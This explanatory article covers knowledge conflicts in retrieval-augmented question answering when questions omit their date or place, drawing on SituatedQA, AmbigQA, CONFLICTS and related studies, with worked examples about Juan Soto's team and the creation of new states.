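# Knowledge conflicts in retrieval-augmented question answering when a question leaves out its date or place

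## How a question-answering system comes to hold two different answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Language models are neural networks trained to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and they learn many facts in the process. That text ends at some date, called the model's knowledge cutoff, and retrieval supplies later information. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes RAG as helping models with factual questions beyond their training data.

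A model in such a system can get an answer from its training or from the documents the system retrieves. When the two sources give different answers, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. Sometimes one source is wrong. But many questions have different correct answers depending on the date or place, and people often leave those details out.

### One question through the system

Take "Which team does Juan Soto play for?" Soto is a baseball player, and Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, use the question to illustrate an experiment on outdated knowledge. The model in their illustration has a cutoff at the end of 2024 and recalls the San Diego Padres. A newer passage reports that Soto joined the New York Mets in 2025. (Soto was still a Met in the 2026 season, according to MLB.com's *Chances Soto will return from IL this year?* (2026).)

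Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave RAG its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and their system still shows the steps clearly. Before the system could take any questions, they cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. A neural network called the document encoder turned each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers. A second network, the query encoder, does the same to each question. Earlier training on questions with known answers had adjusted both networks so that a question's vector lines up with the vectors of passages that answer it.

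When the Soto question comes in, the system scores every passage by the inner product of the two vectors: it multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Writing $x$ for the question, $z$ for a passage, and $q(x)$ and $d(z)$ for their vectors,

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^\top q(x)\right).$$

Only the best few passages go any further (five or ten, during training). The system joins each of them to the question as plain text and passes the result to the generator, a language model called BART with 400 million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. For each passage the generator works out how probable a given answer $y$ is. In one version of the system, the final probability is a sum over the passages, weighted by how well each one matched:

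$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

Neither formula has a term for when or where the user is asking. If the question leaves these out, they can affect the answer only through whatever the collection happens to contain. The collection also has its own date. A passage from the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia would have supported neither the Padres nor the Mets, because Soto had just finished a first season with the Washington Nationals.

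Lewis and colleagues tested this dependence directly, though their aim was to show how easy the system is to update. They listed 82 national leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They then asked the same model the same questions, of the form "Who is the President of Peru?", with a Wikipedia copy from each date. With the 2016 copy, the system named the 2016 leader 70% of the time, and with the 2018 copy it named the 2018 leader 68% of the time. When the dates didn't match, it named the 2016 leader 12% of the time with the 2018 copy, and the 2018 leader 4% of the time with the 2016 copy.

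Later systems tend to simplify the last step. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, describe the typical approach as retrieving a small set of passages, then having a large language model use them to answer the question. In their experiments, they put up to ten Google results into the prompt, the text a model receives as input, with an instruction to provide "a direct, concise answer". The model processes all the passages at once and determines how much each one affects the answer, with no explicit weighting.

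A question-answering system draws on its generator's parameters as well as the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues call these parameters the generator's parametric memory ("memory" for short), as opposed to the searchable collection outside it. When they gave their generator, BART, the words "The Sun" with no passage, it completed the title of Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*. On one standard test, their system also correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. A system that could only copy answers from passages would have got none of them right. The same ability allows a model to answer "San Diego Padres" when the passage it is given is about the Mets.

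The second example, "When was the last time states were created?", depends on place. For the United States the answer is 1959, when Alaska and Hawaii became states. For Nigeria it is 1 October 1996. Both answers come from *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021), a dataset of questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them. Unlike the two Soto answers, they are true at the same time. Nigeria still had 36 states in October 2026, according to Premium Times' *State Police* (2026), a report on a proposed constitutional amendment. That could change, since the National Assembly has received 56 requests for new states, although Majeed (2026) is sceptical in *Many Nigerians want more states, but constitutional hurdles won't make it happen*. The answer therefore also depends on the date, but it changes much more slowly than the answer to the Soto question.

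### Three kinds of conflict

Most researchers follow the survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) and sort knowledge conflicts by where the two answers come from. A context-memory conflict is between the retrieved text and what the model learned in training, an inter-context conflict is between retrieved passages, and an intra-memory conflict is within what the model learned in training.

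In a **memory-passage conflict**, the model's recalled answer differs from the one in the retrieved passage. In the Soto case, the model recalls the Padres and the passage gives the Mets. The other question also produces this conflict if the model recalls 1959 and the search returns an article about Nigeria. Xu and colleagues name two main causes, outdated training text and misinformation that someone has put on the web or into the conversation. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a later survey, also lists updated information as a prevalent cause. Retrieval cannot fix outdated training text because it doesn't change the model's parameters. In a sense it creates the conflict, since without a passage the model would have answered "Padres" and nothing would have contradicted it.

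A **passage-passage conflict** is a difference between two retrieved passages. A search on Soto may return a 2023 match report and a 2025 one, and a search on new states may return one page about Hawaii and another about Nigeria. Liu and colleagues measured how often ordinary searches produce such differences. They took questions that earlier annotators had labelled unambiguous, ran them through Google and had people read the results one at a time. For about 25% of the questions, at least two results led to different answers, and those questions had 2.47 distinct answers on average. For "When did Kendrick Lamar's first album come out?" the results gave July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s. Questions that lack a date or a place would probably produce conflicts more often, since the ones tested were supposed to have a single answer.

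In a **conflict within memory**, the model has stored more than one answer to the same question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes it as a model generating different responses to similar inputs, mostly because its training data disagreed. For example, Soto spent the 2024 season with the New York Yankees, so training text that runs to the end of that year would include both the Padres and the Yankees as his team, and the wording of the question might affect which one the model gives. The Padres answer was therefore out of date before the cutoff, a detail missing from the illustration. The question about states could yield 1959 in one phrasing and 1996 in another. Xu and colleagues add that editing a fact directly in the parameters, one way to fix stale memory, can also leave the model inconsistent in this way.

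### How researchers find out what a model knows

Detecting a conflict between a model's memory and a retrieved passage requires knowing what the model would have answered without the passage. The method is closed-book question answering, in which the model answers from memory alone. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced the term in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* They trained T5, a Google language model, to answer questions without any supporting text, and found that larger versions did better. Closed-book answers also show that a model's memory goes out of date. Wallat and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about stable facts such as birthplaces and about facts that had changed in 2025, after its training cutoff. A second model judged its answers correct for 57.0% of the stable facts and 11.5% of the changed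 ones. They attribute the 11.5% to lucky guesses and to changes announced in advance.

Roberts and colleagues took some of their questions from Natural Questions, a dataset that much of the work on knowledge conflicts also uses. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, built it from anonymised Google searches of eight words or more that several people had made within a short time. They kept a question if a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five results. An annotator then decided whether the question was a good one, marked the paragraph or table on the page that answered it, and where possible marked a short answer inside that. The public release has 307,373 training questions, each with one annotator's answer. Annotators rejected 14% of questions because they were ambiguous, incomprehensible, requests for opinions or one of a few other types.

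That filter removed place-dependent questions more often than time-dependent ones. Zhang and Choi point out that a time-dependent question does not seem ambiguous to annotators, who give the answer that is current that day. Place-dependent questions do seem ambiguous, because annotators cannot agree on which place to assume, so the filter often removed them. The dataset therefore has many questions like the one about Soto and few like the one about states.

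Most experiments use an open version of the dataset, which comes from *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019). This version keeps only the questions that have short answers, drops any answer longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words) and removes the Wikipedia page. Each remaining item is a question with one or more acceptable answer strings. Removing the page also removes the best clue to the date or country the annotator had in mind.

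Scoring is usually by exact match. A program puts the model's answer and the reference answer in lower case, strips out articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and checks whether the two strings are identical. If the reference answer is "New York Mets", then "The New York Mets." matches but "Mets" does not. "October 1, 1996" does not match "1 October 1996" either, because the program does not reorder dates. Exact match has lasted because it is easy to run and reproduce, but it rejects some correct answers because they are worded or formatted differently from the reference.

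Roberts and colleagues showed how strict exact match is by reading 150 Natural Questions answers it had marked wrong. Only 93 (62%) were really wrong. Another 20 differed from the reference only in phrasing, 20 were correct answers that the annotators had not listed, and 17 were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the time or article they referred to. One of these questions was "who is the secretary of state for northern ireland". The reference answer was Karen Bradley, and the model gave James Brokenshire, her immediate predecessor. After dropping the unanswerable questions and correcting for the other two groups, the researchers put the model's accuracy at 57.8%. Their best version had scored 35.2% under exact match. The sample is small, and most of the correction has nothing to do with dates, but about one in nine of the answers marked wrong came from a question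 that left out its time or article.

### Where the usual test breaks down

In the Northern Ireland case, the model gave one name from memory, the reference answer was another, and the scorer recorded a mistake. Most research on knowledge conflicts likewise assumes that only one of two differing answers can be right, and grades the model on whether it gives the answer from the correct source. This is a good test when a passage is forged or a page gets a birthplace wrong.

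It does not work for Soto or for the states. The Padres were the right answer in 2023 and the Mets are the right answer in 2026, so the model's memory and the newer passage can both be accurate for their own dates. For the states, even preferring the more recent source does not help, because 1959 and 1996 are both correct today for askers in different countries. A model that answers "1959" to someone in Lagos is wrong, but neither its memory nor the passage about Nigeria contains a false fact. The model lacks the asker's location, which is in neither source.

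## Questions whose answer depends on when and where they are asked

Zhang and Choi give a formal definition that covers both the Soto question and the one about states. They take a question $q$ together with the circumstances in which someone asks it, which they call the extra-linguistic context. Circumstances have a type $t$, either time or place, and a value $v$. For time the value is a date or a year, and for place it is a country, city or other political unit. Let $a(q, t, v)$ be the correct answer for someone who asks in those circumstances. The question then depends on time, or on place, if two values give different answers:

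$$\exists\, v_i \neq v_j \ \text{ such that } \ a(q, t, v_i) \neq a(q, t, v_j).$$

The Soto question depends on time but not on place, because on any given day its answer is the same in Lagos and New York. The question about states depends on both. An American asking in 1950 needed the answer 1912, the year Arizona became a state. For simplicity, Zhang and Choi vary time or place but not both at once, so their data has no answers for a specific country on a specific date.

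### Hard cases for the definition

Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty to Astana in 1997, so the correct answer to a question about the capital depends on when it is asked. Zhang and Choi use this example to show how much an annotator has to know, since someone who knows only the current capital will assume the answer never changes. The government also changed Astana's name to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and back in 2022, so the correct answer in 2021 was "Nur-Sultan". Exact-match scoring treats this change of name the same way as a change of capital.

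The definition also sets no limit on how far apart the two dates can be, so taken literally, it makes many geography questions time-dependent. Zhang and Choi give "What's the biggest country in Europe excluding Russia?" as an example of an *independent* question, but the usual answer is Ukraine, which only became independent in 1991. The annotators presumably had the recent past in mind, and the dates Zhang and Choi attached to the independent questions came only from 2018 to March 2021. In practice, the yes/no label means something closer to "the answer has changed recently or could change soon".

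Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, replace the yes/no label with twelve classes for how soon they expect the answer to change, from "within an hour" to "never". They add a second label for whether that speed varies. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games and not at all between them, while the date of an annual summit changes once every year. Of their 4,031 questions, some of which come from SituatedQA, 1,121 have a speed that varies. The labels started out as guesses by a language model, Meta's Llama 3.3, which Piryani and colleagues prompted 13 times per question. Human annotators who checked 240 questions chose the same class 76% of the time, so the classes are decent estimates.

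Zhang and Choi's annotators were split on the question "When were electric trains introduced". The answer is the same everywhere if the asker means anywhere in the world, but it varies by country if the asker means "here". Both readings are reasonable, and the definition doesn't settle which one to use because it assumes that $q$ has one correct answer in each set of circumstances. Zhang and Choi dropped questions with split votes and questions that most annotators answered "maybe", which together made up 11% of the data. One of the dropped questions was "What are the measurements of a vintage oil can?"

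A question can also rest on a false presupposition. Nobody can correctly name the chief executive of Google in 1990, because the company did not exist. Zhang and Choi consider only circumstances in which the question makes sense. Without that restriction, nearly every question about a company or an office would count as time-dependent, because there was a time before it existed. The same problem can arise with place, although they don't discuss it. For example, "When was the last time states were created?" has no correct answer for someone in a country with no states.

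Finally, the size of the place matters. *Location, Location, Generation* (2026) compares the web sources that ChatGPT cites when users declare different locations, using an index where 0 means location makes no difference. For questions about nearby things, the index was 0.14 between two US cities and 0.28 between cities in different countries. For other place-dependent questions it was 0.17 and 0.43, and for questions with no local element it was 0.00 and 0.03. The index compares sources, not answers, so it is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that for many questions the country matters more than the city. The topic also matters. Among place-dependent questions, those about public services scored 0.57 because the answers cited each state's own government sites, while those about telecoms and utilities scored 0.02 because the answers cited national sources.

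### How Zhang and Choi built SituatedQA

They started from four English question sets: the open version of Natural Questions (NQ-Open), WebQuestions, the English part of TyDi QA, and MS MARCO. They had annotators mark whether the answers to about 9,000 of these questions depend on when the question is asked.

The original annotators had thrown out so many place-dependent questions that Zhang and Choi made new ones by removing the location from NQ-Open questions that had one. One program found the place name, and another identified its grammatical role. Zhang and Choi deleted the name if it modified another noun, deleted both the name and the preposition if it followed one, and replaced the name with "we" if it was the subject, so a question about a named city became "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" They skipped questions with more than one place name and questions that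 would have been left with three words or fewer. About 2,000 stripped questions went to the annotators.

Annotators labelled each question "yes", "maybe" or "no" for dependence, and a question counted as dependent if at least two of them chose "yes". Zhang and Choi measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.62 for time and 0.56 for place, which are moderate to fairly good values. Agreement varied with the source of the questions, and was 0.68 for Natural Questions whose answers were in tables but 0.45 for MS MARCO. A new group of crowdworkers also labelled 50 questions of each type, and their labels matched the existing test labels on 94% of the questions for time and 84% for place. A neural classifier did about as well as the new group.

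The next step was to collect answers, this time for NQ-Open questions only. For a time-dependent question, a worker searched a February 2021 copy of Wikipedia and wrote a short timeline with the current answer, the previous one, and the dates when each began and ended. Take "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" Reggie Miller held the record until Ray Allen passed him in 2011, and Allen still held it when the workers were looking. Zhang and Choi turned timelines like this into test items in two ways. One kind of item used the date on which an answer became true (here 2011), to imitate people asking about recent news. The other used up to two random dates from the period in which it was true, such as 2014. They mixed in independent questions with a random date attached. (Stephen Curry passed Allen in December 2021, so this timeline was out of date within the year.)

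For a place-dependent question, the worker saw the question with its location removed, the location itself and the original answer. The worker checked that the answer was right for that location, then added up to two more locations with their answers. For the question about large cities, the data has Tokyo in first place and Shanghai in third.

A second worker then reviewed the answers, except for the timelines in the training set. Reviewers marked 70% of the time answers and 85% of the place answers as correct, and could revise the rest. The finished data covers about 2,400 time-dependent and 500 place-dependent questions. Many of the time-dependent answers lasted about a year before they changed, though some lasted far longer.

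### How common these questions are

Zhang and Choi estimate that about 16.5% of NQ-Open questions have answers that depend on when or where they are asked. The shares are much higher in their own dataset, which they built to contain many such questions. Depending on the part of the dataset, 28% to 36% of questions depend on time and 37% to 46% on place.

For time, the reason is upsampling. A pilot had shown that only about 15% of Natural Questions depended on time, but that the rate was much higher when the answer came from a table in the Wikipedia article and not from a paragraph. That makes sense, since tables hold things like records, office holders and season counts. Zhang and Choi therefore took most of their training questions from the ones with table answers:

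| Source | Training questions | Labelled time-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answer in a table | 2,911 | 41.6% |
| Natural Questions, answer in a paragraph | 408 | 11.1% |
| WebQuestions | 367 | 29.9% |
| TyDi QA (English) | 412 | 23.5% |
| MS MARCO | 340 | 13.6% |

Weighting the rates by the number of questions gives about 34%, close to the 36% reported for the training set. The 16.5% estimate lies between the two rates for Natural Questions and is closer to the lower one, as expected if most answers come from paragraphs.

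The 37% to 46% figures are the shares of questions whose answers came to depend on the asker's location once the place name was removed. In the remaining questions, removing the place name made no difference to the answer, as with "in Paris" in a question about who designed the Eiffel Tower. These figures are not estimates of how common such questions are, because nobody typed the stripped questions into a search engine. People do sometimes supply the place or date themselves. About 4.4% of NQ-Open questions include a place name that the answer depends on, and another 5.1% mention a year. But the original filtering makes it impossible to tell from this data how often people leave out a place.

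In a later study, *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) reached a similar figure for time with a different method. They trained a classifier to separate questions with stable answers from those with changing ones, and ran it on 500 questions from each of several benchmarks. It labelled 18% of Natural Questions as changing, 17% of MuSiQue, 12% of SQuAD, 10% of HotpotQA and 6% of TriviaQA. The classifier had a weighted F1 score of 0.91 out of 1 and mistook stable questions for changing ones twice as often as the reverse, so the true shares may be a little lower. Its figure of 0.1% for 2WikiMultihopQA looks too low, because the paper lists two questions from that benchmark whose answers had changed by 2025.

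They also found outdated reference answers in every benchmark they looked at. Natural Questions lists Beijing as the answer to "what city is the next winter olympics in", but by 2025 the answer was Milan, and since the February 2026 Games it has been the French Alps. A TriviaQA question about who is fifth in line to "the throne" leaves out both the date and the country.

Benchmarks probably understate how often people ask such questions. Pletenev and colleagues built their training data from questions that users asked an AI chat assistant during internal testing. Most of these had changing answers, so they had to generate 1,449 stable questions to balance the set. These testers aren't typical users, but the difference has an obvious cause, since people who build benchmarks try to avoid questions whose answers will expire.

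### Dependence and ambiguity

A question can have several answers for reasons unrelated to date or place. The best-known collection of such questions is AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset built from NQ-Open. Its annotators looked for every plausible answer to each question and, when they found more than one, rewrote the question once for each answer. They judged more than half of the questions ambiguous. For example, one rewrite of "Where does the new fallout game take place?" specifies *Fallout 76*, and its answer is Appalachia.

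In AmbigQA, 13% of the examples were ambiguous because of an unstated time. Zhang and Choi argue that this underestimates how many questions depend on time, for two reasons. First, a question can depend on time and also be ambiguous in another way, so knowing the date settles only part of the problem. In the Fallout question, for example, "new" depends on the date, but a series can also have two recent games. Second, annotators tend not to treat an unstated date as an ambiguity, as had already happened with Natural Questions.

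The two problems often mix in Zhang and Choi's data. Only about 40% of their answers for 2018 exactly matched the original Natural Questions answers. They read 50 of the mismatches and attributed 12% to their annotators' mistakes. Most of the others came from questions with several possible answers (such as "Three movies made from Agatha Christie's novels") or from the same answer in another form, such as "Chamberlain, Wilt".

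Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, offer a way to put both problems in one formula. They distinguish uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is clear. If $d$ stands for one interpretation of the question, then

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{d} p(a \mid d)\, p(d \mid q).$$

For the Soto question, each $d$ is the question with a date filled in. A model might be sure of the answer for 2023 and for 2026, and still be unsure which year the user means. For a question about "the Giants", each $d$ specifies either the football team or the baseball team. The formula treats the two kinds of question alike, but a system can get the current date from a clock and often the place from a phone, whereas usually only the user can say which Giants they meant. That seems to me the best reason for treating them separately,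 though a clock doesn't help when the user means a date other than today.

Ambiguity also seems harder to detect. The best method that Cole and colleagues tried on AmbigQA, using Google's PaLM model, was right 58% of the time, while labeling every question ambiguous would have been right 53% of the time.

Part of the trouble is that the AmbigQA labels mix questions that have several interpretations with questions that have several compatible answers. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test, under which a question is ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous by this test, since Tbilisi and Atlanta belong to different Georgias. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe can all be correct at once. The test rules out 206 questions that earlier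 work had labelled ambiguous in AmbigQA's data, including one about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, for which annotators had listed a peak, a state and a country. It doesn't quite settle the Soto question. The Padres and the Mets can't both be Soto's team at once, but whether that makes the question ambiguous depends on whether the date is part of the interpretation or is always taken to be now.

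### Four types of underspecification

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use the broader term "underspecified" for any question whose interpretation is impossible to pin down without more context. They sort such questions into four types:

- A necessary component is missing, as in "what's the capital?" with no country.
- A word or name could refer to several things, as in the question about the Giants.
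- The perspective or level of detail is open. The First World War "broke out" at one moment politically and at another militarily.
- The standard is open, as in a request for the "best" smartwatches.

A missing place fits the first of Huang and colleagues' four types, and a missing date would probably go there too, but none of the four is specifically about time. This matters for the question in their title, which comes from Natural Questions. The reference answer is Manchester City, but OpenAI's GPT-4o answered Leicester City. Huang and colleagues point out that the question leaves open which championship, what "richest" means, and the time frame. Their classifier identified the first two but missed the time frame, as human annotators tend to do.

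That classifier is Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, prompted to label each question as fully specified or underspecified. Huang and colleagues ran it on 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and on all 824 questions in FRAMES, which require combining several facts. It labelled 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of the FRAMES questions as underspecified, and the other two sets fell in between. The low figure for TriviaQA is plausible because quiz questions are written to have one answer. Models scored worse on the underspecified questions in all four sets, and rewriting the questions mostly raised the scores.

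The shares are rough estimates. The classifier matched existing labels on 71% of 855 questions, about half of them underspecified, and was right on 77% of 150 questions that one of the researchers had checked by hand. If it had mislabeled 29% of underspecified questions and 29% of the rest, it would have flagged at least 29% of any dataset, even one with no underspecified questions. It flagged 15.9% of TriviaQA, so its error rate must vary with the kind of question, and there is no simple way to correct the totals.

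The FRAMES figure looks especially doubtful. The classifier flagged a question about who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811, because historians disagree about what killed Franz Liszt's father. That makes the answer uncertain, but the question is clear, if convoluted, and adding a date or place would not help. Since FRAMES is a benchmark of hard questions, a classifier that confuses hard questions with vague ones will overstate how many of its questions are vague.

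Huang and colleagues chose not to use AmbigQA's labels for the 855 questions. AmbigQA's annotators had different thresholds for ambiguity, and they searched Wikipedia for every possible answer, so they found distinctions that an ordinary reader would never notice. Huang and colleagues did include some clear-cut AmbigQA examples in the hand-checked set.

### Questions about images

Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, audited E-VQA and InfoSeek, two benchmarks in which a model sees a picture and has to look up a fact about what it shows. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they counted missing time and missing place separately. They found that 59% of E-VQA questions and 47% of InfoSeek questions were ambiguous.

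| What the question leaves out | E-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute (height or diameter, for instance) | 21.5% | 17.3% |
| Place | 27.5% | 30.3% |
| Time | 10% | 2% |

The examples suggest that most of the questions counted in these very high rates have some problem other than a missing place. "In which country or region does this animal live?" has two acceptable answers, North America and the United States. "When is the mating period?" could be answered with a season, a month or an age. Neither answer changes with the date or location of the person asking, so neither question is dependent in Zhang and Choi's sense, and Lee and colleagues would probably not even count the habitat question as ambiguous. Ma and colleagues trace the problem to how the benchmarks were built. The questions came from templates and automatic conversion from a database, which dropped the qualifiers.

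The missing detail still affects scores when a system finds a passage about the right subject. On 664 InfoSeek questions where one system had done so, repairing only the wording of the questions raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 75.1%. Correcting only the reference answers made almost no difference.

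## When two different answers contradict each other and when both are right

Two answers to a question contradict each other only if they are offered for the same date, the same place and the same reading of the question. They also have to exclude each other. Write an offered answer as $(a, d, p, r)$, where $a$ is the answer, $d$ the date, $p$ the place and $r$ the reading. Two offered answers contradict each other when

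$$d_1 = d_2, \quad p_1 = p_2, \quad r_1 = r_2, \quad \text{and } a_1 \text{ and } a_2 \text{ cannot both be true.}$$

Two answers can differ without contradicting each other. For example, "April 1912" and "10 April 1912" are both correct answers to the question "When did the Titanic set sail?"

"The Padres" for 2023 and "the Mets" for 2026 are compatible because they apply to different dates. "The Padres" for 2026 and "the Mets" for 2026 contradict each other, and the first is false. But a RAG system mostly handles answers without dates. The model recalls "Padres" with no date, the retrieved passage may or may not include one, and the question has none. Whether the two answers contradict each other depends on the dates someone assigns to them.

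In the question about states, 1959 is the answer for the United States and 1996 is the answer for Nigeria, so they can both be right on the same day. A page that gave 1998 for Nigeria would contradict the page that gave 1996. The answer also depends on what "state" means. Someone who means sovereign states probably wants 2011, when South Sudan became independent.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, use the same idea to separate old passages from false ones. They label a set of passages a temporal conflict if each passage was true at some time, and misinformation if at least one is incorrect. For many of the temporal cases, they put a date on every passage and had GPT-5 write a question that names a year, which leaves one right answer. GPT-5 did best of the seven models tested, answering 68.0% of the temporal cases correctly,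 while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 19.5%. Models evidently have trouble with dated passages even when the question includes the year.

Real passages are often harder to sort because they don't include their own date. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025), which compares answers from sources in different languages, gives an example. An English source describes modern drugs that can cure hepatitis C, while a Spanish one describes older treatments that were only partly effective. The two look like a factual contradiction, but the researchers concluded that the sources came from different periods.

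### The case for reading an unstated date as "now"

Most people would call "the Padres" a wrong answer to the Soto question in 2026, and not a right answer for another year. The argument for that view has three premises:

1. Someone who asks a question without a date wants the answer that is true when they ask.
2. On any given day, the question has one correct answer.
3. A reply without a date is a reply to the question as the asker meant it, so it is a claim about today.

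It follows that an older answer, given without a date, is false and contradicts the current one.

Some evidence supports the first premise. Zhang and Choi argue that people often see no ambiguity in a question with only one answer for the present time and place, because they normally assume both, as the annotators of Natural Questions did with dates. Some systems have this assumption built in. The one in *Faithful Temporal Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources* (2024) uses the time a question was created as its reference time. But this evidence is about annotators and engineers, and nobody asked the people who typed the questions what they meant. For the Soto question, the present tense of "does play" is better evidence.

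The third premise seems strongest to me. A user who reads "San Diego Padres" can't tell that the model's information is years old and will take it as current.

One objection is that people also ask about the past. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of question answering about time, uses the example "What caused the economic crisis during Trump's presidency?" The asker could mean 2017 to 2021 or something more recent, and the survey reports that current systems often assume the most recent crisis. This example may not count against the default, because the question does state a period, though one that fits two presidential terms. The objection still holds for "Who was the manager?", typed by someone who has been chatting about the 2016 baseball season. The survey lists earlier conversation among the things that can fix the time of a question. The first premise should therefore be narrowed to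 something like present-tense questions with no earlier conversation that sets a different time.

*Detecting Temporal Ambiguity in Questions* (2024) rejects the default and classifies a question as ambiguous if it has several answers because its time frame is unclear. Under that definition, the Soto question has no single right answer without a date. This is largely a disagreement about convention, and the convention determines whether a system that says "the Mets" has answered the question or guessed what it meant.

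When passages have no dates, a system that correctly assumes the asker means now still has to work out which passage is current. Even the newest passage it retrieves may be out of date, because the search may not have found a recent one.

People also seem to make little use of dates. When Liu and colleagues had annotators choose between conflicting search results, the annotators most often chose an answer because most of the results agreed on it. Fewer chose an answer because it was the most up to date. This may be due more to the task than to the annotators, who saw each result's text and website domain and would often have had no date to go on.

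An undated "Padres" is still wrong, but an older answer is acceptable if it comes with its date. For example, "The Mets; he was with the Padres in 2023" is entirely true and also gives an answer to a user who meant the 2023 season.

### Why place has no such default

Zhang and Choi say that people normally assume a question is about the present time and place. But the person answering can only apply these defaults if they know when and where the question was asked. An annotator who labels a question a few months after someone typed it can assume nearly the same present as the asker, but may be on another continent, and the question doesn't reveal where the asker is. This is why the Natural Questions annotators could agree on the present but often rejected place-dependent questions as ambiguous.

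Dates also have an order, which places lack. Given two dated answers and a question about today, a system can prefer the later one and will usually be right. No similar rule can choose between an answer for Nigeria and one for the United States. Preferring the larger country, for example, would give the wrong answer to everybody in the smaller one.

It isn't always clear that the asker means "here", as with the question about electric trains. A system that gives a single answer to such a question has picked a place, even if no one designed it to.

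### Sorting conflicts by type

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 search queries with an average of 9.2 Google results each. It tests whether models respond differently to different kinds of disagreement. The queries come from four existing datasets: SituatedQA, QACC (the dataset by Liu and colleagues), FreshQA, which covers fast-changing facts, and ConflictingQA, which contains controversial yes/no questions.

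Google's short snippets made some compatible answers appear to conflict. The snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates, and only the full articles showed that these dates marked different events in the company's history. Cattan and colleagues therefore gave annotators the most relevant 512-token passage from each page. Two annotators labelled each query independently and then resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result.

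| Category | Queries | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without hedging |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Summarise the disagreement neutrally |
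| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the most recent answer; mentioning older ones is optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the false source |

To tell complementary answers from conflicting ones, the annotators asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all of them at once. The answers to the states question are complementary because a person can accept both 1959 for the United States and 1996 for Nigeria, so the expected response gives both.

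Cattan and colleagues class outdated answers as incompatible with current ones, as with the sources on same-sex marriage that gave 35, 37 and 38 countries. But one person could agree with all three numbers if each came with its date. They are incompatible only if the reader takes each source as a claim about today. CONFLICTS therefore has a built-in default of "now" for questions without a date, and no equivalent default for place. I think that is the right choice for most queries, for the reasons above, but a system that follows it will sometimes discard the answer that the user wanted.

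A combined answer covers only the places that the search returned. Someone in India, where Telangana became the newest state in 2014, gets nothing useful from an answer about the newest states in Nigeria and the United States. Cattan and colleagues mention asking the user a clarifying question instead, but chose the combined answer because they wanted one approach for every category.

### How well models do on CONFLICTS

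Cattan and colleagues first asked five models to name the category of each query, given the search results and a definition of each category. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 65.3%, and Qwen 2.5 72B did worst, at 53.1%. Always guessing "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

They then had models answer the queries and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each response had the form expected for its category. Its judgments matched those of human raters on 89 of 100 examples. For the query "How many people have been on the International Space Station?", one response failed because it treated a figure of 258 as of May 2022 and another source's figure of more than 260 as conflicting. Another passed because it gave 279 as of March 2024 and then listed the older figures with their dates.

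With a plain prompt, models produced the expected kind of response 59.4% to 68.3% of the time. Having the model name the category and then answer in a separate step added about 9 points on average, while doing both in one step added 5.5. Giving the model the true category added about 24. Models had less trouble finding the answer. On the 228 queries with a single correct answer, plain-prompt responses included it 87% to 92% of the time. Many failures were in how the response presented the answer.

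The average gain of 24 points says little about dates and places, however. For the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its "thinking" mode on, the share of expected responses (%) was as follows:

| Category | Plain prompt | Model names the category, then answers | True category supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information and misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
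| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

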